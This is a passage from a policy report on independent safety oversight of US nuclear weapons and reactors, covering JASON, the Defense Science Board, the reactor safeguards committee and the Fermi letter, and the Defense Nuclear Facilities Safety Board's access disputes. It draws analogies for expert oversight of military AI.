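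The panel was only partly independent, since Foster had directed a laboratory whose designs it was judging and it relied on the laboratories for its calculations. Foster's background probably made the report harder to dismiss. The panel could not settle whether the Navy should redesign Trident. It said the data for a credible analysis did not yet exist and asked the government for a fuller review.

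To address the weaknesses it had found, the panel recommended that the burden of proof in any dispute fall on those who claimed that a weapon was safe. It said a permanent advisory committee should report directly to the secretaries of defense and energy, and the directors of the three laboratories should be able to reach both secretaries when they had an exceptional concern. The panel also wanted Congress to let laboratory experts hold government posts with real authority and then return to their old jobs. The law at the time limited them to giving advice. This was a serious handicap because a few laboratories and contractors employed most of the experts, and the government faces the same shortage of experts in AI.

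The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a watchdog group's review from the mid-1990s, found that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the military had retired the weapons involved. Much of that was due to the end of the Cold War, which made old weapons easier to give up. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the defence ministry set up a review of Britain's nuclear weapons in light of the panel's report.

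Some faults got a faster response than the Fowler letter did. When the new three-dimensional calculations raised doubts about some nuclear artillery shells, the departments quickly modified the shells, which the panel praised. The safety system could respond quickly to a new and specific finding, but it did much worse with an old problem that affected many weapons and that officials had already come to accept.

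### Rival laboratories as critics

The panel also wanted a permanent source of criticism within the programme, so it proposed a "red team" for each weapon to look for faults in the design and in the way crews handled it. Los Alamos and Livermore would each chair the review of the other's warheads. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, would lead the search for faults in military operations. Nobody could review a weapon they had helped to develop. A red team that could not agree with the designers could take the dispute to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the two secretaries.

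Los Alamos and Livermore had competed for decades to design the country's warheads, so each had the skill to find the other's mistakes and somewhat enjoyed finding them. The panel valued this rivalry so much that it urged the government to keep paying for two fully independent design teams. The plan's weak spot was Sandia, which would have led the search for defects in complete weapon systems even though it had engineered many of their safety devices and had no rival laboratory to check them.

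Peer review became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing its weapons with nuclear explosions. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002. Each laboratory director judges the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and says whether resolving any problem would require a nuclear test. The head of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment. The directors must use red teams that include experts from the other two laboratories to review and challenge the evidence.

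The law also protects what the directors write. Their reports go to the secretaries of defense and energy, who may add comments but must send the originals to the president "without change". The president then forwards them to Congress. Fowler had no such protection, because the general he wrote to could decide how far up to send the warning.

The guarantee covers only what a director chooses to write. The red team reports to the director of the laboratory it criticises, and the laboratory depends on the NNSA for much of its budget. A director who said that a warhead needed a nuclear test would start a political crisis over whether to resume testing, so some directors might look hard for a milder conclusion. The NNSA has occasionally sought outside checks. For example, it asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, to review the laboratories' estimates of how plutonium parts age.

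Reporting to the president does not guarantee that faults are fixed, either. Stevens records that Sandia contributed to an annual report to the president on nuclear weapon safety from 1976 to 1984, and SRAM-A remained on alert throughout those years. Those reports came from the departments that had put off the repairs. The 2002 law improves on this by giving the president and Congress the directors' own words, but it does not require anyone to fix a fault by a given date.

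Rivalry between the laboratories also weakens if they don't practice designing weapons. In 2015 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended new design competitions that would include building a prototype and testing it without a nuclear explosion. Engineers who have only maintained old warheads may be less able to find flaws in someone else's new design.

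AI companies also have the skills to examine their rivals' models, and OpenAI's engineers could probably find faults in Claude that no government tester would think to look for. But Los Alamos and Livermore work for the same government, which owns their designs and can order them to share their files with each other. A company that let a competitor's staff examine an unreleased model would give away commercial secrets, and the competitor would profit from a damning report even if it was unfair.

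## JASON and the Pentagon's appointed science boards

Scientists who work for neither the developer nor its rivals would have less to gain from a damning or a favourable report. JASON, a group of academics that chooses its own members, has reviewed secret programmes for the American government since 1960. The Defense Science Board, which the Pentagon set up in 1956, took on similar questions, but the defense secretary appointed its members. All three physicists on the panel that criticised Trident had ties to one of these groups. Drell belonged to JASON, Townes helped to found it, and Foster became chair of the Defense Science Board in 1990, the year the panel reported.

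### How JASON works

About 20 atomic physicists started JASON, named after the hero of Greek myth, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik shook Washington's confidence in American science. In *JASON past, present, and future*, Finkbeiner (2011) counted 30 to 40 members, most of them academics and all with Top Secret clearances. By then only half were physicists.

JASON's members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. JASON wants specific, answerable questions, and it answers them with equations and arguments from first principles. It says it does not advise on policy. The agencies pay through MITRE, a non-profit company that runs federally funded research centres and handles JASON's contracts and logistics. In 2004 members received $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have earned consulting for industry.

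JASON's members have careers elsewhere, so an agency that dislikes a report cannot do them much harm. They can stay as long as they like unless JASON's own management asks them to leave. In 2011, JASON's incoming head had been a member for 14 years, which was less than the median. Because members stay so long, they often know a programme's history better than the officials running it.

One sponsor gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example of why this matters. If an agency director wanted a technology that turned out not to work, the agency's own science board would be reluctant to reject it and would politely recommend more research, whereas JASON would reject it without hesitation.

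But the agency still chooses the question, supplies the files and decides who may read the answer, and it can stop paying. JASON is also secretive about its membership. According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged their membership in 2019. Outsiders therefore have no list of names to check for members who also consult for a company under review.

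### Two attempts to cut JASON off

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, told JASON to admit three people. JASON replied that they did not meet its criteria, and in March DARPA ended the relationship. DARPA provided nearly half of the group's budget and handled the other agencies' money too, so it could stop all of JASON's work. The defense secretary's office asked the research office above DARPA to look into the matter. That office took JASON on in June, so the group kept control of its membership, but only because someone senior to DARPA valued its work.

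In March 2019 the same research office, by then under Mike Griffin, refused to renew the contract. The Pentagon told MITRE to wind up the work by 30 April. It said that ending the contract made "economic sense", though JASON cost about $7 million a year, an amount that POGO calculated the Pentagon spent every six minutes. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) noted that officials had not ruled out asking the group for advice again. The decision became public when Representative Jim Cooper asked the head of the NNSA about it at a hearing on 9 April, according to Aftergood's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019).

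The NNSA wanted to keep the studies it had under way, so on 25 April it offered JASON its own contract. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) gives the June terms as $5 million for three studies over eight months. Meanwhile, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote that a permanent solution was needed.

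FAS (2019) reported that Congress had directed the Pentagon in December 2019 to make a new arrangement with JASON, and expected the acquisition office to manage it instead of the research office. The Pentagon requested no money for the group in its next budget, but the House added $3 million for overheads, as FAS reported a year later. Congress can evidently preserve such a group against a department's wishes, but it has to keep watching the budget.

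JASON was still working in 2026: its *Plutonium Aging*, written for the NNSA, is dated 25 March of that year and carries MITRE's address. JASON's report numbers normally begin with the year of the study, and this one begins with 25, so the group was probably working in 2025 as well. It is less clear which office now holds the main contract. The Pentagon took it back after the NNSA rescued JASON, but the group's position could change again, because the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains a section on modifying JASON's advisory role, according to the bill-tracking site BillSponsor.

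### Vietnam

JASON's most famous study began in the mid-1960s, after a member heard a senior officer remark that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the enemy guessing. War games at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, had also produced encouraging results for the use of nuclear weapons. Four JASON members, including Dyson and Gomer, studied the idea and finished a secret report in March 1967.

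The JASON members concluded that small nuclear weapons would achieve little against an enemy spread thinly over a wide area. The United States, however, had concentrated its troops and supplies in large bases. If the other side obtained a few such weapons and used them in the same way, it could destroy most of the American ability to fight in Vietnam. RAND's war games had given optimistic results for an American first strike, but the JASON members also analyzed how the enemy could respond.

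Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at a government-funded research institute, said that to his knowledge talk of using nuclear weapons in that war stopped after the report. This is weak evidence that the report had influence, because officials may never have been close to using nuclear weapons. The introduction to the Nautilus Institute's copy of the study by Dyson and colleagues says two other 1966 JASON studies had a major effect on Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, but it doesn't say the same of the nuclear study.

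Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had largely expected their conclusions. He had ethical objections that the report left out, and he would not have helped write it if he had expected a different answer. The analysis can still be sound, but its authors were not neutral, even though they were independent of the Pentagon. A reader who saw only the equations would not have known why they had taken up the question.

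The electronic barrier turned out worse for JASON. One of the studies that impressed McNamara proposed a line of sensors, linked to computers, to detect soldiers and supplies moving south. Supporters saw the barrier as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, but the Air Force used such sensors to find bombing targets in Laos. Dyson maintained that a separate group, JASON East, had done the barrier work, but most accounts credit JASON.

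When JASON's role became public, protesters targeted members regardless of their views on the war. Someone burned down Gordon MacDonald's garage, and Richard Garwin was called a "baby killer". Some members resigned, and others moved JASON towards unclassified work on subjects such as the climate. *The Jasons*, Panofsky's (2006) review of Finkbeiner's book on the group, describes a conflict of values that physicists still face when they work on national security and try to stay independent. Scientists who answer a narrow question about sensors have no say in how the sponsor uses the sensors, but the public may still hold them responsible.

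### The test ban and some cancelled weapons

JASON had worked on nuclear test bans since its founding, at first on how to tell a secret explosion from an earthquake. In 1995 it studied whether the United States could trust its own nuclear weapons without testing them. Drell led the group, which included experienced designers from the weapons laboratories, and it concluded that the country could. According to Finkbeiner, this finding allowed President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although the Senate later refused to ratify it. The study comes close to a joint assessment, since the designers knew how the weapons might fail and JASON's academics had no weapons programme to defend.

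JASON's other visible successes are mostly cancelled projects. It found that an electric rail gun small enough to fit on a tank would need too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon dropped the army's programme. Peter Zimmerman, a State Department official, paid $20,000 for a JASON review of the "hafnium bomb", which enthusiasts thought could pack the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the project. Zimmerman estimated the saving at tens of millions of dollars or more.

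These cases make JASON look somewhat better than it is, because people are more likely to talk about a cancelled weapon than about a bad piece of advice. JASON does not formally track what happens to its reports, and between half and three-quarters of them are classified. Sponsors praise its objectivity but also call its members arrogant and naive.

### Plutonium and the sponsor's blackout

The best public test of JASON's judgment over time is its three studies of aging in the pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Plutonium slowly damages itself through radioactive decay. Conventional explosives compress the pit to start the weapon's first stage. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if the first stage produces too little energy, the second stage fails completely.

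| Year | Finding | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Most types have credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years | More research, including on artificially aged plutonium |
| 2019 | No impending problem, but computer models may not hold for old pits | More research, and a return to pit production "as expeditiously as possible" |
| 2026 | Pits are ageing slowly, and the changes do not cast doubt on present performance | Further experiments, and a production capability in case of later trouble |

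For the middle report, the Senate had asked for a full review, but NNSA (2020) told Congress that this was too much for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter. JASON noted that the laboratories had described their research plan only briefly and that a detailed assessment would need more information. It still urged the government to restart pit production quickly, because the factories would take many years to build and some pits would be 80 years old by then.

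That is a reasonable argument for insurance, but how much insurance to buy is a policy question, and JASON says it stays out of policy. The timing also looks bad. The NNSA, which wanted to make at least 80 pits a year, had rescued JASON from closure that spring, and in November JASON endorsed a return to production. There is no public evidence that gratitude or fear influenced the letter, and JASON had disappointed the NNSA before, when one of its studies helped to stop a new warhead under President George W. Bush. Still, a group that had nearly lost its funding should ideally not have reviewed a project so important to the agency that rescued it.

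The 2026 report is evidence against capture. In July the NNSA gave the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the production plan, a copy of the unclassified summary with all the findings blacked out (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). The redactions cite the exemption for internal deliberations, one of the exemptions the government used to withhold its framework for AI testing. The NNSA released the summary on 7 August, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026), but kept the full report secret.

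Once critics had the text, they described its findings less carefully than JASON had. *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) took it to mean that ageing poses no risk to the existing stockpile. The introduction to *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) dismisses ageing as a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. JASON vouched only for present performance, and it still wanted the country to be able to make pits. Even so, the summary gives the NNSA little support for hurrying, and Congress would have had trouble learning that if the text had stayed blacked out.

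Sponsors have gone further with other reports. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* records that a 2018 study of satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, was unclassified until someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that the government then classified it.

### A board the Pentagon appoints

The defense secretary could appoint up to 45 people to the Defense Science Board and chose its chair. Members served terms of one to four years, which had to be renewed annually, and many came from the defense industry. The board picked its topics from requests by the Pentagon or Congress, assigned a task force to each, and published many of the reports.

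Appointed members can deliver bad news. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing from storage. A task force of the board, led by the retired general Larry Welch, reported that attention to nuclear weapons had declined sharply since the Cold War. Welch had once led the Air Force, so it was hard to argue that he didn't understand it.

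The weakness of the appointed boards is that the defense secretary controls their membership. FAS complained in 2020 that the first Trump administration had appointed political allies to a sister body, the Defense Business Board. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin removed hundreds of members from the Pentagon's boards in 2021, and Hegseth dismissed the boards' members again in April 2025. A new secretary may have good reasons for wanting new advisers, but board members who hope to keep their seats, unlike JASON's members, have to consider how the secretary will react to a report.

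The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to keep such boards impartial and open to public scrutiny. An agency must publish a charter for each board and renew it every two years. It must balance the members' points of view and prevent improper influence by the appointing official or any special interest. Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice and minutes afterwards. A federal official approves every agenda and can adjourn a meeting.

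The Act's exceptions matter most for secret work. An agency can close a meeting to discuss classified information, and the Act does not apply to boards advising the CIA or the director of national intelligence. Task forces can also meet in private if they report to the full board, and task forces did most of the Defense Science Board's work. The balance requirement is hard to enforce because the law does not define which points of view a board needs. A secretary could appoint people from three competing AI companies to a board on military AI and claim that it was balanced.

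JASON avoids these rules because it advises the government through a contractor. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a panel that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration, and the government has not applied the Act to JASON. JASON therefore does not need an official to control its agenda, but it also does not have to have a charter, keep minutes or publish a list of its members.

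### Conflicts of interest

Most outside members of the Pentagon's boards serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work no more than 130 days a year. A criminal law bars them from taking part in a matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. They must report their financial interests to the agency's ethics officials, who keep the forms confidential.

The rules are less strict than they sound. An agency can waive the ban if its need for the member's services outweighs the risk from the conflict. Another exemption lets members advise on matters that affect their employer's whole industry, as long as the employer is not specially affected. The Defense Science Board's charter kept members out of individual purchases, so much of the board's advice was general enough to fit this exemption. An engineer from an AI company could not help choose the winner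 of a contract but might be free to recommend that the Pentagon buy far more AI.

The question has become more pressing since the Pentagon merged the board with the Defense Innovation Board in 2026 to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Pentagon had created the innovation board in 2016 to bring in ideas from the technology industry. Its first chair, Eric Schmidt, was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A merged board could usefully combine expertise in weapons and software. It could also let the largest suppliers of AI advise their largest customer, depending on whom the secretary appoints.

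*Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board* (Seck, 2026) reports that the secretary will lead another board himself. This leaves little distance between him and its advisers, who will have to voice any disagreement with him in meetings he runs.

### Either design applied to AI

In January 2017, JASON published a report for the Pentagon on AI research, warning that the neural networks of the day were hard to verify and not yet very reliable. The Defense Science Board's list of reports includes a February 2025 briefing on the security and reliability of generative AI, but only people with a government access card can open it.

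JASON's control over its own membership is worth copying, but its summer studies are better suited to a slow-changing subject like plutonium than to AI, because a developer may have replaced its model by the time a study ends. The members could study a question that stays relevant longer, such as whether the Pentagon's testing methods would reveal a model that ignores contradictory evidence. They would need the developer's test records for that, and neither MITRE's contract nor a Top Secret clearance obliges a company to share them.

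Independent academics may also be harder to find in AI than in nuclear physics. Universities employ many good AI researchers, but companies own the most capable models and can offer academics consulting fees, computing power and jobs. JASON's members choose new members themselves, which can keep out a defense secretary's friends, but they are less likely to notice a conflict of interest that most of them share. Because JASON usually keeps its members' names private, outsiders would be unable to point out the conflict either.

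JASON could calculate how often a model would be wrong, but it would also need to recruit different people to find out how often a tired duty officer would catch the error. In 2011 its incoming head planned to remind sponsors that the group did not think it could usefully do social science.

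## Nuclear safety boards created by law

JASON has no legal right to see files or publish reports. Congress has twice given such rights to nuclear safety experts. In 1957 it required public reports from the committee that reviewed plans for reactors, and in 1988 it created a board to oversee safety at the plants and laboratories that make the country's nuclear weapons. Congress changed the law after officials withheld information from the public in the committee's case, and again after they withheld information from the board itself.

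### A letter about the Fermi reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up its first reactor safety committee in 1947, under the physicist Edward Teller. The members had clearances and advised the AEC in secret on the hazards of reactors and where to build them. In 1953 the AEC merged the committee with a second panel to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest, because Congress had told it in 1954 both to promote civilian nuclear power and to license it. A legal study for the industry described the AEC as "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator", according to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the licensing.

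In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit, and planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, which turns the common form of uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it uses up its original fuel. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor, and sodium can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

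Much of the evidence on how such a reactor would behave came from EBR-I, an AEC test reactor in Idaho with about a sixtieth of the planned output. In a stable reactor, a rise in temperature slows the chain reaction, but in EBR-I it sometimes had the opposite effect. In November 1955 scientists there ran an experiment they knew might melt the fuel. The operator misunderstood an order and began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The incident took less than two seconds, but part of the core melted.

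The committee met on 3 June 1956 and sent its letter three days later. It had seen no facts or calculations showing that the Fermi reactor would be unsafe, but it found "insufficient information" to give assurance that the companies could run it at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the companies could get this information before the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its own research. The committee wanted proof that the design could not have EBR-I's instability. It also wanted evidence that melted fuel could not collapse into a mass that would restart the chain reaction, and that the containment building would hold if the core melted.

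The letter was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that the recommended experiments would give the committee the assurance it wanted, but some members' confidence was as low as 50%. In a later letter, Brooks wrote that new technologies always surprise their designers, and that many of the surprises are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. He thought a prototype was the best protection, since experiments could only test what someone had already thought to check.

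### How the letter got out

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the reactor's ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support the AEC's request for research money that the subcommittee had cut. He also reported them to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the joint congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, who had a long-standing feud with Strauss.

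Anderson asked for the whole letter. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, thought such documents should stay private because they were misleading on their own. His staff and the committee often argued and revised the conditions for a reactor until the committee was satisfied. The commissioners also claimed that disclosure would impair their advisers' independence. Advisers may indeed be less candid if their passing doubts are made public, but a committee is not very independent if the agency it criticises can keep that criticism from Congress.

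The AEC offered Anderson the letter if he kept it confidential, and he sent it back. He argued that Congress, local governments and people living near reactors were entitled to know the hazards. On 16 July he told the governor of Michigan what the letter contained. The public had learned of the warning only because one commissioner broke with the others and disclosed it.

The AEC issued a conditional construction permit on 4 August, four days before the ceremony. The companies would have to resolve the safety questions before getting a licence to operate.

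### Public reports and the Supreme Court

In September 1957 Congress gave the committee a legal basis in the Price-Anderson Act, which was mainly about insurance. Power companies did not want to run reactors without protection against enormous claims, so the government promised to cover up to $500 million per accident beyond what private insurers would pay. According to the NRC history, the staff director of Anderson's committee had suggested that figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC's own staff thought the chance of a catastrophe was too uncertain to calculate usefully. Congress was asking the public to share that risk, which made it harder to justify hiding the experts' opinions of each reactor.

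The act required the committee to review applications to build or operate power reactors and certain other reactors, and to make its reports public except for any classified parts. The AEC also had to hold public hearings, but it still appointed the committee's members and decided who got a licence.

By November 1957, the committee was writing reports under the amended law. One of them, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), reviewed a planned test reactor in Ohio. Anyone can still read that report and four others through the NRC's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*.

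Meanwhile, trade unions had challenged the Fermi permit. An appeals court ruled for them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961 by seven votes to two. It held that the AEC could allow construction first and make its final safety finding when the companies applied to operate the reactor. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that once a company had spent millions, there would be pressure to let it go ahead. The Court confirmed that the AEC could permit construction despite its experts' doubts, but did not decide whether the reactor was safe.

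### What the meltdown proved

The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) reviewed an application to run the finished reactor at very low power. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The accident injured nobody and did not release dangerous amounts of radiation outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

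The accident confirmed only some of the letter's concerns. The committee was right that melting fuel was a realistic danger, but the instability seen in EBR-I did not cause the accident, and the fuel did not collapse into a new critical mass. The building held, but the accident was much milder than the ones the committee had wanted it to withstand. The letter had also asked for more evidence rather than predicting an accident, and by 1966 engineers had worked on the design for ten years.

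Brooks's additional letter looks better in hindsight. The zirconium came from a lining that designers had added late to limit the damage from a meltdown, and it was the sort of detail he had in mind. A prototype built far from Detroit might have revealed the fault. The case for a prototype also applies to AI models in military use, because a list of known failure modes may leave out the one that causes an accident.

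The committee also reviewed some military reactors. In March 1958 it reviewed SL-1, a small reactor built for the army in Idaho. SL-1 exploded in January 1961, killing its three operators. The AEC's chairman asked for the committee's records a week after the accident, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1961) sent him the relevant minutes four days later. The AEC could then compare what the reviewers had considered with what went wrong. But the duty to publish covered licence applications, and a government reactor like SL-1 did not need a licence.

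The committee had little formal independence, since the AEC chose its members. But the members had other jobs, mostly at universities and companies, and they unanimously approved a letter that shocked the AEC. That is good evidence that the AEC had not captured the committee at the time, although the private bargaining Price described could have weakened other findings before anyone outside saw them. The 1957 act let the AEC keep choosing members but ended its control over who could read the committee's reports, which was probably more valuable than changing the appointments would have been.

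### A board for the weapons sites

The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants and, for the most part, regulated itself. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes serious harm to workers, neighbours and the environment during the Cold War, when the government shielded the plants from outside scrutiny to maximise production. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). By law, the board advises the energy secretary in the secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the sites (quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026).

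The board has seats for five nuclear safety experts, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Its cleared staff review documents and observe work, and it keeps resident inspectors at some of the department's ten active defence nuclear sites, which GAO's *DOE and the Nuclear Safety Board* maps. The board oversees the buildings and the work inside them, such as taking weapons apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, but it has no say over the safety of a weapon's design, which the military's safety groups and the laboratories judge.

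The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board may also see weapons secrets when its work at the sites requires it. This legal right is much stronger than any access the AI arrangements give outside experts.

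Before publishing a formal recommendation, the board must assess the risk and consider whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The secretary then ordinarily has 45 days to publicly accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. A secretary who accepts it must write a plan for carrying it out. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm its advice, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

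### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the board. POGO's *Public comment on nuclear safety boards access to information* (2018) pointed out that the order redefined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundaries. Workers inside a weapons site are usually the people most exposed to an accident there, and the new definition would have kept the board from making recommendations to protect them.

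The order also restricted information about less hazardous facilities, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018). DNFSB staff calculated in a presentation that the order could limit the board's oversight to 29% of defence nuclear facilities and end it at WIPP, the underground waste repository in New Mexico (DNFSB, 2018). The staff had an interest in the dispute, and their figure described what the order would allow rather than what the department had done. The board's members objected unanimously to the order in a letter to the Senate Armed Services Committee (DNFSB, 2018).

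Congress responded in its defence act for fiscal 2020 by limiting the secretary's power to deny access and clarifying that the board could see internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. The department replaced the order in June 2020. That October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that parts of the original had been inconsistent with the law, as HSToday reported. The replacement did not remove all the concerns, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020), so Congress told the board and the department to write an agreement on access, which they signed in 2022.

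The fix seems to have worked for a few years. The law requires the board to tell Congress every six months which requests the secretary has denied. Summers (2025), then the board's acting chairman, reported no denials for the first half of 2025.

### Access denied again

On 10 March 2026 two senior Energy Department officials sent new instructions to the department's site managers. The officials told staff not to give the board draft standards or information about internal deliberations, and to refer any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters and its lawyers. They argued that the board only advises, that its staff had at times asked for more than the law allows, and that the department had to protect the president's and the secretary's confidential deliberations.

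Congress had already settled the point about deliberations, and under the law the board decides what it needs, although an agency may reasonably question whether a request is within an inspector's legal authority. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the DNFSB (2026) noted that the memorandum cited the clause excluding weapon safety from the board's functions but omitted the next sentence, which gives the board access to weapon information.

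One dispute concerned the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a device, a hazard much like the one in Fowler's 1974 letter. For a review of the testers, the board's staff had asked for 33 documents and met twice with the experts involved. The day after the memorandum, the NNSA paused its cooperation to consider whether the review was within the board's authority. As of July, the board had been unable to carry out the review.

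In its July report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history". The NNSA had shut the board's staff out of safety meetings and withheld schedules of experiments with plutonium in Nevada. The board also counted requests that went unanswered for a long time as denials. It had asked, for example, for a list of regulations that the department might let expire. The department did not reply, and in May it issued a rule adding expiry dates to several of its regulations, by which time the list would have been of little use to the board.

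Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately comment. In August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. According to a letter from senators published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the department says it is moving from compliance with procedures to accountability for performance. The senators feared that the changes weakened safety protections, and asked the department's inspector general whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording. The board had been asking since March to see the department's planned changes to its safety standards.

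### Accepted, rejected and delayed

The Department of Energy formally accepted the board's recommendations for many years. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, says the department had never rejected one. The department has since rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons, at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. Work continued after the rejection, and the board required yearly reports on the department's own improvements there, but the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

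Accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that the department will carry it out promptly. The department wrote a plan to carry out Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety rules, but by July 2026 it still had not finished the work it had promised the board. It had also missed the April deadline to respond to an investigation at Pantex that began with workers' complaints about the quality of safety components. The investigators had found 19 ways to improve safety.

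A secretary can more easily accept the board's advice and let the deadlines pass than reject the advice, since a rejection leads to a second round with the board and an explanation to Congress, while the board responds to a missed deadline with another letter.

It is hard to tell how many accidents the board has prevented, because it is unclear which of the repaired faults would have led to one. The board also caused some of its own problems. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) noted that poor relationships among the members had made the agency less effective, though it had since fixed most of the problems that earlier reviews identified. There is little sign of capture by the department, whose main complaint is that the board asks for too much.

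### One member and no quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023 and regained it when Patricia Lee joined in September 2024. Then the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The inspector general found that the board had last had all five members before the Covid pandemic.

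The law that restored the board's access in 2019 made this harder to fix because, as GAO pointed out, it also stopped members in most cases from staying on after their terms. Thomas Summers therefore left in October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Lee's term ends in October 2027, so the board could soon have no members.

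After a year without a quorum, the board can offer "only nonbinding advice", according to a GAO report quoted by The Spokesman-Review. In early 2026 it lost the power to issue formal recommendations, which the secretary had to respond to but did not have to act on.

The board's staff kept working. Before leaving, Summers had given senior officials some of his powers, including the power to demand reports from the department, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40* reported. Some career officials at the department cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering. The board disputes this, because the law requires the secretary to cooperate whether or not the board has a quorum.

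In October 2025 Summers, the board's departing acting head, said he had heard that the White House was vetting two candidates (Exchange Monitor, *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*). In mid-November 2026, no nominee to the board was before the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)*. The board is legally far more independent than the Atomic Energy Commission's committee was, because the energy secretary cannot dismiss its members or choose their replacements, but a president can disable it by not nominating anyone.

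### A right to an answer

The AEC's committee gained the right to have its advice made public, and the board gained both that right and the right to a reply. Neither body could stop a project or close a facility, whereas a regulator with that power could have refused the Fermi permit or kept a weapons building closed until its owner made repairs.

Brooks made a good case that the committee should advise and leave the decision to the AEC. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger, and the AEC should then decide how much danger to accept, given the importance of the programme. If the experts could stop the programme, they would have to judge how much the country needed it, and they might soften their findings to avoid causing a crisis. The official in charge could also blame them for any delay. When the experts only advise, the official has to take responsibility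 for rejecting a warning.

This division works only if an official who ignores a warning faces consequences. Congress, the press and the courts can examine a published rejection, but they have less to examine when a secretary doesn't answer. The board can't fine the department or suspend its operations, so it needs Congress to hold hearings, cut budgets or refuse to confirm officials until the secretary answers.

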